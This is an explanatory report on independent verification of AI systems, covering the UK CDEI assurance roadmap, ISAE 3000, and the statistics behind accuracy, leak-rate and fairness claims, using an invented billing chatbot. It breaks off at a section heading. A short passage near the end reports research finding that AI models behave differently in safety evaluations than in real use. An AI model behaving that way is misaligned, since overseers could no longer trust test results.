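# Independent verification of AI systems by professional services firms, start-ups and public bodies

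## What does it mean to verify that an AI system does what it claims?

Independent verification of an AI system means that an outside party checks what the system's developer (the company that built it) or deployer (the company that puts it to use) says about it. These claims may concern the system's accuracy, safety or fairness, or how the company's staff manage their work. Accountants, testing companies and regulators all do such checks, and they usually call this work assurance, a term from accountancy. They gather and judge evidence about a claim, then report a conclusion to people who rely on it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) applies the term to AI in its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the findings.

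Take an invented case. A software vendor sells an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat and can grant small refunds, and an electricity supplier is thinking of buying it. The vendor makes five claims about the agent:

- (a) It answers at least 95% of billing questions correctly.
- (b) It never reveals another customer's data.
- (c) It treats language groups equally when it grants refunds.
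- (d) It changes only after someone at the vendor has approved the change and logged the approval.
- (e) It reduces complaints.

The supplier cannot tell from a sales brochure which of these are true. Neither can the people whose bills the agent will be explaining.

### Result and manner

On 8 December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that later became DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, a plan for an AI assurance industry. The CDEI hoped to see the industry thriving in the UK "within the next 5 years", or by 8 December 2026. Established professional services firms and start-ups would sell assurance services and, together with public sector assurance bodies, independently verify whether AI systems "do what they claim, in the way they claim".

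The vendor makes the claims, not the AI system, so a verifier has to start by establishing exactly what the vendor has said. Claims (a), (b) and (e) concern results ("what they claim"), while claim (d) concerns manner ("in the way they claim"), meaning how the system works and how people build and run it. Claim (c) could be either. If "equally" means that Polish and English speakers get refunds at the same rate, the claim concerns results. If it means that the agent's decisions don't depend on language, the claim concerns manner, and equal refund rates would not prove it.

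An approval log matters even to a supplier that only wants correct answers, because test results go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its surrounding software and as users change their habits. If a verifier scores the agent at 96% in March and the vendor swaps in a cheaper model in April, the March score no longer describes the product in use. If claim (d) holds, the supplier can at least find out that the model changed.

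The CDEI raised another weakness of test results in the extended version of its roadmap (2021). A performance test shows whether a system meets its requirements, but cannot show whether those requirements were sensible. The CDEI wrote that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing. The agent could apply the supplier's refund rule perfectly in every conversation even if the rule were unlawful.

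A good process does not guarantee good results either. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure that assesses both. To judge the process, a verifier interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people affected by the system. To judge the outcomes, the verifier examines data, models and experimental results. The researchers tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing help. They treat process and outcomes as incomplete signals that complement each other, and do not try to prove that a good process causes good outcomes. That seems right for the agent too, because the vendor could approve and log every change and still sell a product that gets a fifth of all bills wrong.

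### Trust and trustworthiness

The CDEI based its case for assurance on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness, citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. Trust is an attitude people have towards an agent, while trustworthiness is whether the agent and its makers deserve that trust. If the supplier installs an agent that leaks customers' data, its trust was misplaced. If it turns down an agent that would have served its customers well, it loses that benefit through what the CDEI calls unjustified mistrust. Justified trust requires a system that deserves trust and people who trust it for good reason.

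It follows that the purpose of assurance is not to raise trust as such, since advertising can do that. A verifier who finds that claim (b) is false, and so prevents the purchase, has done the job properly. This is in slight tension with the CDEI's other hope, that assurance would speed up AI adoption and grow into an industry worth billions of pounds. Assurance may well do both, but only for the systems that pass.

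Even when an AI system is trustworthy, two problems must be solved before a buyer has good reason to trust it. The first, which the CDEI calls an information problem, is that somebody has to evaluate reliably and consistently whether the system is trustworthy. The vendor holds the conversation logs, test results and code, while the buyer has only a brochure and perhaps a demonstration. The second is a communication problem, since the evidence has to reach each audience in a form it can use. The buyer's head of security may want forty pages on how the system looks up customer records, while a customer who has just typed in an account number wants to know whether that was safe. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also observed that members of the public care as much about which organisation does the assuring as about how it does it.

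Brundage and colleagues doubt that the leading AI developers can solve both problems alone by publishing everything, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because companies that check "their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. Outsiders who see only what a company publishes cannot tell the exact conditions of a test or whether the company withheld a bad result. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to a vendor of billing agents.

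### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Accountants faced these problems long before AI agents were on sale, and the CDEI borrowed their solution. Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, an engagement needs three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) explains these requirements in two short guides, *The five elements* and *three party relationship*.

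The three parties are the responsible party (here the vendor), which answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner (the verifier), who examines it, and the intended users of the practitioner's report (the electricity supplier). ICAEW requires at least one user other than the responsible party, though a company's own board can be that user when its managers answer for the operations being examined. The responsible party must also acknowledge its responsibility, which matters in practice. If the supplier loads last year's tariff into the agent and the agent quotes it accurately, the two companies may disagree about whether the agent answered incorrectly. The CDEI noticed that developers tend to say that they only make a tool and the buyer must use it properly, while buyers say that the developer must make it work. The verifier needs the vendor and supplier to settle this before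 anyone counts errors.

The subject matter must be identifiable, and people must be able to measure it consistently and gather evidence about it. "The agent" is too vague, since the vendor may be running several versions at once. For claim (a), a workable subject matter would be the answers that one named version gave to billing questions in March. For claim (b), it would be the agent's replies and the controls on its access to customer records; for claim (c), the agent's refund decisions, sorted by the customer's language; and for claim (d), the release history and the approval log. For claim (e), it would be the complaints that reach the supplier, which are outside the agent.

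The Financial Reporting Council (2020), which issues the UK edition of the standard, distinguishes two types of engagement by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the verifier measures the subject matter. For example, the vendor scores the agent's answers and reports a figure of 96%, and the verifier examines how the vendor arrived at it. In a direct engagement, the verifier puts the questions to the agent and scores the answers.

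Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject matter, and they probably cause the most trouble with AI. ICAEW wants them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In claim (a), for example, it is unclear whether "correctly" covers an answer with the right amount but the wrong due date, or a hard question that the agent passes to a human colleague. If the vendor leaves these handovers out of the count, its score goes up and the criterion is no longer neutral.

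The word "equally" in claim (c) is harder to verify because it could mean equal approval rates or equal treatment of people entitled to a refund, and testing cannot settle which the vendor meant. Suppose that 200 English speakers and 100 Polish speakers ask for refunds, and the agent grants half the requests in each group. The approval rates match, but if 100 of the English speakers and 70 of the Polish speakers were entitled to a refund, the agent has turned away at least 20 entitled Polish speakers and possibly no entitled English speakers.

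The CDEI thought a universal standard of fairness was very unlikely. It suggested that people agree on ways to measure bias and let the acceptable amount depend on the setting. Where opinions differ, it argued, neither the vendor nor the verifier can simply impose criteria, because the verifier's report justifies trust only if its users accept the benchmark behind it. DSIT later wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The CDEI had made the same complaint in 2021 about the AI "audits" then on sale, which relied heavily on the auditor's own judgement.

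Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Twenty billing questions chosen by the vendor would fail on both counts. Claim (b) includes the word "never", so even a great many conversations without a leak cannot prove it. Claim (e) needs a comparison with what would have happened without the agent, because complaints may also fall if the supplier cut its prices that month or if customers can no longer find the complaints form.

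The conclusion states how much assurance the verifier obtained. Accountants use two levels, reasonable assurance (the higher) and limited assurance. A sound conclusion on claim (a) would name the version, the period and the definition of a correct answer. A sound conclusion on claim (b) would have to be more modest than the vendor's wording. The CDEI warned that false certainty can itself cause harm, because people stop guarding against a risk they believe is gone.

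### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as showing whether something meets stated requirements, and classifies it by who does it. It is a first-party activity when the provider does it, as when a vendor tests its own agent. It is a second-party activity when someone with a user's interest does it, as when a prospective buyer tries out the agent. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. These definitions depend on control rather than payment, so a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work.

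Writers on AI audits often define second and third parties differently from the standards bodies. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on auditing under the EU's AI Act, classes the developer's contractors as second parties, including the "big four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and uses "third parties" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the audited organisation has not hired. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is closer to the standards bodies. It describes third-party auditors as ostensibly independent and as taking on the specific task of the audit, while investigations by journalists and academics, though important, do not conventionally count as audits.

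If the vendor pays a Big Four firm to check claim (a), that firm is a third party, a second party or an external auditor, depending on which paper's definitions are used. A buyer who sees "third-party verified" on a website should therefore ask who hired the verifier and who could overrule it. The standards bodies' sense suits the CDEI's vision best, because the CDEI was counting on a market in which companies pay for assurance. However, ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers among the bodies representing users, which would make their inspections second-party work, even though the vendor has no more control over a regulator than over an accounting firm.

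ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A verifier can be independent without being impartial, for instance if it hopes the vendor will hire it again next year.

### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them affect what a buyer can conclude. Testing means following a set procedure to determine some characteristic of a thing. For example, a tester might put a thousand billing questions to the agent and score the replies. The British Standards Institution sells a testing service that, according to the UK government, assesses a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended.

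An audit is the gathering of information and its objective evaluation against requirements set beforehand. Comparing the vendor's release history with its approval rules is an audit. Usage varies here too. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after a system is in use, and treat it as one part of assurance. Brundage and colleagues use it for examining a whole company, including how its managers make decisions about safety. A "bias audit", which is a check for unfair differences between groups in a system's inputs or outputs, may consist almost entirely of testing.

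Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. When the vendor issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Buyers need to check exactly what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the best-known AI standards, sets requirements for an organisation's management system. A certificate against it would support claim (d) to some degree, but the supplier could not learn from it whether the agent gets 95% of bills right.

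In accreditation, an official body recognises that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. The CDEI's phrase for this was "check the checkers". The national accreditation service, UKAS, does this in the UK, and in September 2025 it was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes between verifying a claim, which means confirming that it is true of past events or results, and validating it, which means confirming that it is plausible for an intended future use. A sales claim such as "The agent reduced complaints at our last three customers" can be verified, but "The agent will reduce complaints at your company" can at most be validated. Claim (e) is in the present tense, which leaves unclear whether it describes past results or predicts future ones.

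### The three groups of verifiers

The established professional services firms in the CDEI's vision are mainly accounting firms and consultancies, which already work with the five elements and would be most familiar with the records behind claim (d). The start-ups sell software and specialist tests, often for a single kind of risk such as bias, and would be better suited to checking claims (a) and (c). Public bodies check AI systems as part of their legal duties. The CDEI described teams at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, as assessing whether organisations using AI comply with the law. A breach of claim (b) would be a matter for those teams whether or not the vendor had hired anyone to check.

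## Which claims can be checked, and how sure can the answer be?

Before the supplier picks a verifier, it needs to know what evidence would settle each of the vendor's claims. A thousand scored answers are good evidence about claim (a), accuracy, but useless for claim (d), because an answer doesn't show who approved the software that produced it. The table below sorts the vendor's five claims by what would prove them, along with two claims common in sales brochures: that a product complies with the law, and that it will keep behaving well.

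| Kind of claim | Example | What would prove it | Main method | What the method cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | (a) At least 95% of billing questions answered correctly | Scores on a representative sample, with an agreed meaning of "correct" | Performance testing | Whether that meaning is sensible |
| Absence of a failure | (b) No customer's data revealed to another | A proof that covers every case | Testing and red teaming; formal verification of simple parts | Testing cannot show that a leak is impossible |
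| Fairness | (c) Language groups treated equally | Results for each group, with an agreed meaning of "equally" | Bias audit | Which meaning is right |
| Internal process | (d) No change without a logged approval | Records that match what was released | Compliance audit, certification | Whether the product works well |
| Legal compliance | "Complies with data protection law" | Facts about the system and a settled reading of the law | Compliance audit, regulatory inspection, conformity assessment | How a court would decide an open question |
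| Effects in the world | (e) Fewer complaints | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | Impact evaluation | Whether the effect would recur elsewhere |
| Future behaviour | "Will stay accurate after updates" | Nothing that exists yet | Risk or impact assessment, then monitoring | Whether the forecast is right |

Brochures tend to mix these kinds of claims. For example, "safe, fair and compliant" contains at least three claims, and a verifier has to separate them before testing any of them.

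The verifier also has to know whether it is answering a set question or an open one. In a blog post on types of assurance, the CDEI (2021) called these compliance assurance, which means comparing a system with existing standards, and risk assurance, which means investigating how a system works without a fixed list of right answers. "Did someone approve every release?" is a compliance question, while "What could go wrong when the agent talks to a customer who can't pay?" is a risk question, and a good answer to it would be a list of findings rather than a pass or fail. People call both audits, so a buyer can easily pay for one thinking it is the other.

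### The spectrum of methods

The CDEI's roadmap arranged the methods on a spectrum from impact assessment, for matters that are uncertain and depend on judgement, to formal verification, for matters that people can measure objectively and with great certainty.

An impact assessment is an attempt to predict how a system will affect people, for example their privacy or equal treatment. The CDEI's example was a questionnaire that Canadian government departments had to complete. It then had 48 questions about risk and 33 about ways to reduce it. The answers determine the proposed system's impact level. An outsider can check whether a department answered honestly and took the precautions it promised, but can't check for harms that haven't happened.

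Impact evaluation is a similar method for use once the system is running, and it suits claim (e). The supplier could randomly send half its enquiries to the agent and half to its staff, then compare the complaints. A price cut would then affect both halves alike, though the result would apply only to this supplier's customers in those months.

A risk assessment, as the CDEI uses the term, covers things that could disrupt the business doing the assessing, such as damage to its reputation. This makes it a poor substitute for an impact assessment. If the agent wrongly refused £3 refunds to customers who rarely complain, they would lose money, but the business might never notice a risk.

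Bias audits and compliance audits are nearer the middle of the spectrum. Compliance audits work best with rules that leave little room for interpretation. ForHumanity, a US non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, requires each rule to be binary (met or not met), unambiguous and practicable, among other things. A rule that someone must approve each release before it goes live meets those requirements, but a rule that the approver must be "suitably senior" doesn't until the vendor and supplier agree on a list of names or job titles. Much of the law is worded more like the "suitably senior" rule, so a verifier who reports that the agent treats customers "fairly" in the legal sense is giving an opinion that a court may reject.

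Certification and conformity assessment rely on the results of other methods. A certifier may test a product, inspect it or audit the company that makes it, and the certificate can't be more reliable than that work. Conformity assessment, as the CDEI describes it, takes place before a product goes on sale, so it can't cover what happens afterwards.

Performance testing compares a system's results with a number set in advance. It is easy to repeat, but it only covers the cases the tester tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software satisfies a stated property for every possible input. This is the strongest result on the spectrum, but it requires a property that someone can write down exactly, such as "never pays a refund above £20" rather than "answers correctly". The CDEI wrote that nobody can give formal guarantees that an AI system's outputs are fair.

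Because each method leaves something out, verifiers sometimes combine several in an assurance case. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence in some quality of a system. For the billing agent, the top claim might be that it is safe to connect to customer records. Narrower claims about access controls, attack tests and daily monitoring would support it, each with its own evidence. This structure lets the supplier's head of security find a step that rests on weak evidence, such as a single afternoon of testing, though it doesn't make that evidence stronger.

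### Claim (a): 950 correct answers out of 1,000

Suppose a verifier randomly selects 1,000 of the billing questions customers asked in March, and the agent answers 950 correctly. The score is exactly 95%, and the vendor would like to say this proves its claim.

If an AI system scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions, its true rate may be somewhat higher or lower, because another thousand questions would probably have produced a slightly different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way. The Wilson formula, which works better for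 scores close to 100%, gives an interval of about 93.5% to 96.2%.

Since that range includes rates below 95%, the result neither proves nor disproves "at least 95%". For the whole range to lie above 95%, the agent would have needed 964 correct answers. A score of 96% would have been too low with 1,000 questions but high enough with a little over 1,800. The vendor could instead claim "at least 93%", which the same 950 correct answers would comfortably support.

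The agent did answer 95% of these questions correctly, as the vendor might point out, but its accuracy on similar questions is less certain. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. An electricity supplier should want the generalised figure, because next month's customers will also ask questions that weren't in March's set.

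Two agents with the same score can also fail in different ways. NIST found that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks: solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on the table problems than on the arguments when given the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to another. In the billing case, one agent might always get the same 5% of questions wrong, perhaps those about a single tariff, while another gets any question wrong one time in twenty. Customers of the second agent could ask again and would usually get the right answer, but customers asking the first about that tariff would get the same wrong answer every time.

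In a 2026 comment to NIST, *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers called accuracy necessary but insufficient. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve measures of reliability. They describe the findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports of AI agents doing worse in use than their benchmark scores suggested.

A confidence interval also covers only the error that comes from which questions happened to be sampled. If the person or program marking the answers wrongly passes 20 of them, the score is two points too high, which is more than the margin of error, and the formula would not reveal it. The definition of the score can matter even more. Say the agent hands 100 of the 1,000 questions to human staff and gets 855 of the remaining 900 right. It has correctly answered 95% of the questions it attempted and 85.5% of the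 questions customers asked. Both figures are accurate, so if the vendor and supplier haven't chosen between them before the test, each will be tempted to pick the one that suits it after seeing the results.

### Claim (b): no leaks in 3,000 conversations

Claim (b) is that the agent "never" reveals another customer's data, so one leak would disprove it. Suppose the verifier runs 3,000 independent trial conversations and finds no leak.

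If the agent leaked in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of getting through n of them without a leak would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. Under this "rule of three", a verifier who sees no leaks in n trials can be 95% confident that the leak rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that limit is one conversation in a thousand. If the agent handles a million conversations a year, the limit allows up to 1,000 leaks a year. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the verifier would need about three million clean trials.

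The rule is better known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley, and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nobody has yet seen it go wrong.

However, the 0.1% is an upper limit, which people easily mistake for a forecast. Suppose a rival vendor has tested its agent in only 300 conversations, also without a leak. Its limit is 1%. A supplier that treated both limits as predictions would conclude that the rival's agent leaks ten times as often, when it knows only that the rival did less testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can mislead people in this way when they use them for further decisions. They prefer to start with an estimate based on everything already known,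 then update it with the test results. For the agent, that might include the record of earlier versions and the design of its access controls. This is sensible provided the supplier can see the starting estimate, because otherwise it could mistake a vendor's optimism for a test result.

Some companies advertise failure rates that would take an enormous test to support. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's account of the case, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously wrong or misleading outputs) below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Someone competent has to check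 each summary against the patient's notes, using a definition of "severe". The settlement required Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures, or have an independent auditor support them. The attorney general had called the rates "likely inaccurate", while Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, as Healthcare Dive reported.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict the risk of bad answers in real use. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but an ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad. The researchers instead estimate the probability that each question produces a bad answer, so a question that gets a safe reply 999 times in 1,000 no longer counts as perfectly safe. They then take the ten riskiest questions in the test. After a suitable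 transformation, the highest probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, and the researchers extend that line to the number of questions expected in real use.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for spotting trouble early, but the margin is wide for a supplier that needs to know whether to expect 10 leaks or 100. The forecasts also depend heavily on which questions happened to be in the test, and assume that real users ask the same kinds.

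Finding the rare failures themselves is harder still. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for efficiently producing realistic examples of a chosen bad behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by brute force and training the model on them.

These calculations hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real conversations. Three thousand rewordings of "What's my neighbour's bill?" are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The calculations fail completely against an attacker, who doesn't pick conversations at random. If one request in ten million makes the agent leak data, an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

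For this reason verifiers add red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. One transcript of a failure is enough to disprove claim (b), but if the testers produce none, the supplier learns only that those testers did not make the system fail with the time and access they had.

The claim that an agent never reveals another customer's data is easier to verify if the vendor puts a small conventional program between the agent and the customer database. The program would open only the record of the customer who has logged in, so even if someone tricked the agent, it would have no other customer's record to reveal. A verifier can inspect such a program line by line and may be able to verify it formally, which is infeasible for a large language model. The verifier can therefore be almost certain that the program opens only one record per login. Data could still leak in other ways,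 such as through a stolen password or personal data left in the model's training material, and each would need its own evidence.

### Claim (c): refund rates of 30% and 40%

The most common measure for claim (c) is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which one group gets a favourable outcome divided by the highest rate for any group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools use this measure, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign.

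Suppose 900 Polish speakers and 900 English speakers ask for refunds. The agent grants 270 of the Polish speakers' requests (30%) and 360 of the English speakers' requests (40%). The impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. By the four-fifths rule of thumb, the agent looks unfair to Polish speakers.

Now suppose a human expert reviews all 1,800 requests and finds that 300 of the Polish speakers (one third) and 400 of the English speakers (four ninths) were entitled to a refund. If every refund went to someone entitled to it, the agent approved refunds for 270 of the 300 entitled Polish speakers and 360 of the 400 entitled English speakers. Both approval rates are 90%, so the ratio by this measure is exactly 1.

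| | Polish speakers | English speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 900 | |
| Refunds granted | 270 | 360 | |
| Share of all requests granted | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Customers entitled to a refund | 300 | 400 | |
| Share of entitled customers paid | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

The agent's decisions are the same in both calculations, so the ratio to report depends on which meaning of "equally" the parties choose. Someone who favours the first ratio might reply that the entitlement rule is the problem, for instance if it requires a form that exists only in English. That could be a good reason to change the rule, but it is a complaint against the supplier that wrote it rather than the agent that applied it. If the parties choose only after seeing the results, the vendor will prefer 1.00 and a customer who was refused will prefer 0.75. The parties should therefore agree on the criteria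 before anyone counts refunds, and the report should state them next to the result.

The impact ratio also has a margin of error, which people often leave out. With 900 requests in each group, a ratio of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.85, so the verifier can't be sure whether the true figure is above or below four fifths. With 90 requests in each group and refund rates unchanged, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 1.12, which includes 1, the ratio when both groups get refunds at the same rate. A small supplier could miss a real difference simply because it has few Polish-speaking customers.

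If claim (c) instead means that the agent's decisions don't depend on language, the verifier could have 500 English requests translated into Polish and count how often the decision changes. It should also submit the English requests twice, because the agent may be inconsistent even within one language. If translation changes 20 decisions and repetition changes 18, language probably makes little difference. If translation changes 60, and most of the changed decisions are refusals in Polish, the vendor should explain the difference.

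Either test requires the verifier to know which group each customer belongs to. The verifier can tell a customer's language from the chat, but the supplier may well hold no data on ethnicity or disability, and good privacy practice discourages collecting it. The CDEI saw this as a trade-off to be settled case by case. A system that passes the test for language may still fail for groups the verifier could not identify.

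Choosing a measure is also a practical problem in the market. The UK government's 2025 roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A verifier who uses such a tool correctly could still mislead the client.

### From the test to everyday use

A verifier may do everything right and still report a figure that doesn't match how the system performs for real customers. The simplest reason is that the test cases were unlike the real ones. Workado, a US company, advertised a tool that was "98 percent" accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had trained its model to classify only academic writing but marketed the tool for general use. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the tool was right 53% of the time, barely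 better than guessing. Even if it was 98% accurate on student essays, a blogger who bought it could not expect the same accuracy on blog posts.

The obvious remedy is to test on real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations from a model already in service, removing identifying details, keeping the opening of each conversation and having the new model continue it. The supplier could do much the same with last month's chats. Outside verifiers often have to use public collections of conversations, and OpenAI warns that older ones may miss current failures or show them at different rates, because people now use AI differently. Replaying old chats is also limited because the customers in them were replying to the old model. If the new agent is curt or overly generous, customers will respond in ways the old chats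 don't contain.

Field testing, in which people use the system in realistic conditions, can fill part of that gap. NIST's ARIA programme combines it with model testing and red teaming. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes model testing as a check on whether a system performs as advertised, while red teaming and field testing, which involve human testers, can uncover effects nobody knew to look for. For example, a tester who is really trying to sort out a bill may paste in a photograph of the meter, which the vendor's test questions didn't allow for.

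Updating an AI system to a new model can fix the faults that a test was built to find and introduce others that the test misses, so rerunning last year's test isn't always enough. The verifier has to ask what has changed and whether the change could cause new kinds of failure.

Products can also behave differently because they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures in tests, which the CDEI cited as proof that even mature assurance systems can fail. AI models can behave differently in tests without anyone intending to cheat. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, apparently in part because the models misjudged what the evaluations were testing.

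Testing is still useful, but a score should come with a description of where the questions came from, which version of the agent answered them and when. The supplier can then compare those conditions with its own, and keep scoring a sample of real conversations after the agent goes live. That monitoring will provide most of the evidence for claims about future behaviour. However, monitoring offers little assurance where a single failure would be intolerable, as with claims about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models.

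### Certificates without standards, and false certainty

Buyers would often rather have a certificate than an interval. The CDEI's roadmap gave several warnings about meeting that wish too readily.

When no standard exists and a certifier relies only on its own judgement, the certificate may give the buyer false confidence. Or the buyer may notice that there is no agreed standard behind it and remain unconvinced, in which case the vendor has wasted its money. If the billing agent had a badge reading "Certified Fair AI", for example, the supplier couldn't tell whether the certifier had calculated 0.75 or 1.00.

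Standards come in several types, and the ones useful for such a badge are the hardest to write. A process standard sets out how an organisation should manage its work. A measurement standard defines how to calculate something, such as an error rate. A performance standard sets the threshold for a pass, and the CDEI expected few of these for AI until people had agreed on how to measure. It recommended starting with process and measurement standards, which is reasonable but leaves a gap that buyers may not notice. A company can follow both kinds of standard exactly and still sell an agent without meeting any standard for an acceptable error rate.

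Progress has been slow. The UK government wrote in September 2025 that technical standards for AI and its assurance were still developing, and that certifying verifiers' methods too early might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It added that certification is static, which makes it harder for verifiers to adopt better methods as they appear. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to testing language models that was open for comments until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, which suggests that evaluators often leave them out. A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers organisations a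 four-stage method for designing their own assessments, and was open for comments until 6 October 2026. Customised tests may well suit each buyer better than a universal one, but they make vendors harder to compare.

The CDEI also warned against imposing objective criteria on matters of judgement such as fairness, which means something very different for advertisements than for medical care. The opposite mistake, it said, is to spend a long time on an open-ended assessment when a recognised standard would allow a quick test. A supplier that wants to know whether the agent encrypts its traffic, for example, needs only a quick test.

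Its warning about certainty applies to every claim that rests on a sample or a forecast. An assessor who promises that a system will cause no harm to society claims certainty about something that is at best probable. An honest report on claim (b) would read something like this: "We found no leaks in 3,000 conversations with version 4.2 in March, chosen to resemble ordinary customer enquiries. This is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. Two testers spent ten days trying to extract other customers' data and did not succeed."

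The FTC's final order against Workado bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of its AI detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. The order also requires Workado to keep that evidence so that someone else can examine it later.

The terms accountants use for how sure they are do not translate into these percentages. "Reasonable assurance", the higher of the profession's two levels, means that in the accountant's professional judgement the evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion. It does not mean that the agent is 95% accurate, or that the accountant has calculated a 95% confidence interval.

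## How does an accounting firm verify a claim about an AI system?

Suppose the vendor hires an accounting firm to check claim (d), that the agent changes only after someone at the vendor has approved the change and logged the approval. Of the five claims, this one probably suits accountants best, since checking who approved what is a large part of their work. A British firm would follow ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard that the five elements come from. An American firm would follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The steps are much the same under both, though some of the names differ.

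### Taking on the work

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) allows a firm to accept the work only if it has no reason to think it will break the rules on independence and its team has the necessary skills. The firm must also expect to be able to get the evidence it needs, and the people who will use its report must have access to the criteria for judging the claim.

Independence matters because a firm that had designed the vendor's approval process as a consultant would be examining its own work. US accountants must be independent of both the company they examine and whoever hires them, according to MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants. If the electricity supplier paid for the examination, the firm would need to be independent of the supplier as well as the vendor. The AICPA's ethics committee has revised its guidance on independence in such work, effective 15 June 2026, according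 to the Journal of Accountancy.

The vendor may also try to limit what the firm can see. If the vendor offers the approval log but not the system that releases new versions, the firm can't find out whether the log is complete. The IAASB tells firms to turn down an assurance engagement if they believe such a restriction would prevent them from reaching a conclusion, unless the law obliges them to accept. Changing the terms later requires a reasonable justification, and even then the firm must not disregard evidence it already has. For example, if the firm finds approvals missing from April's records, the vendor may not have April removed from the period just to avoid the problem.

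### The vendor's written statement

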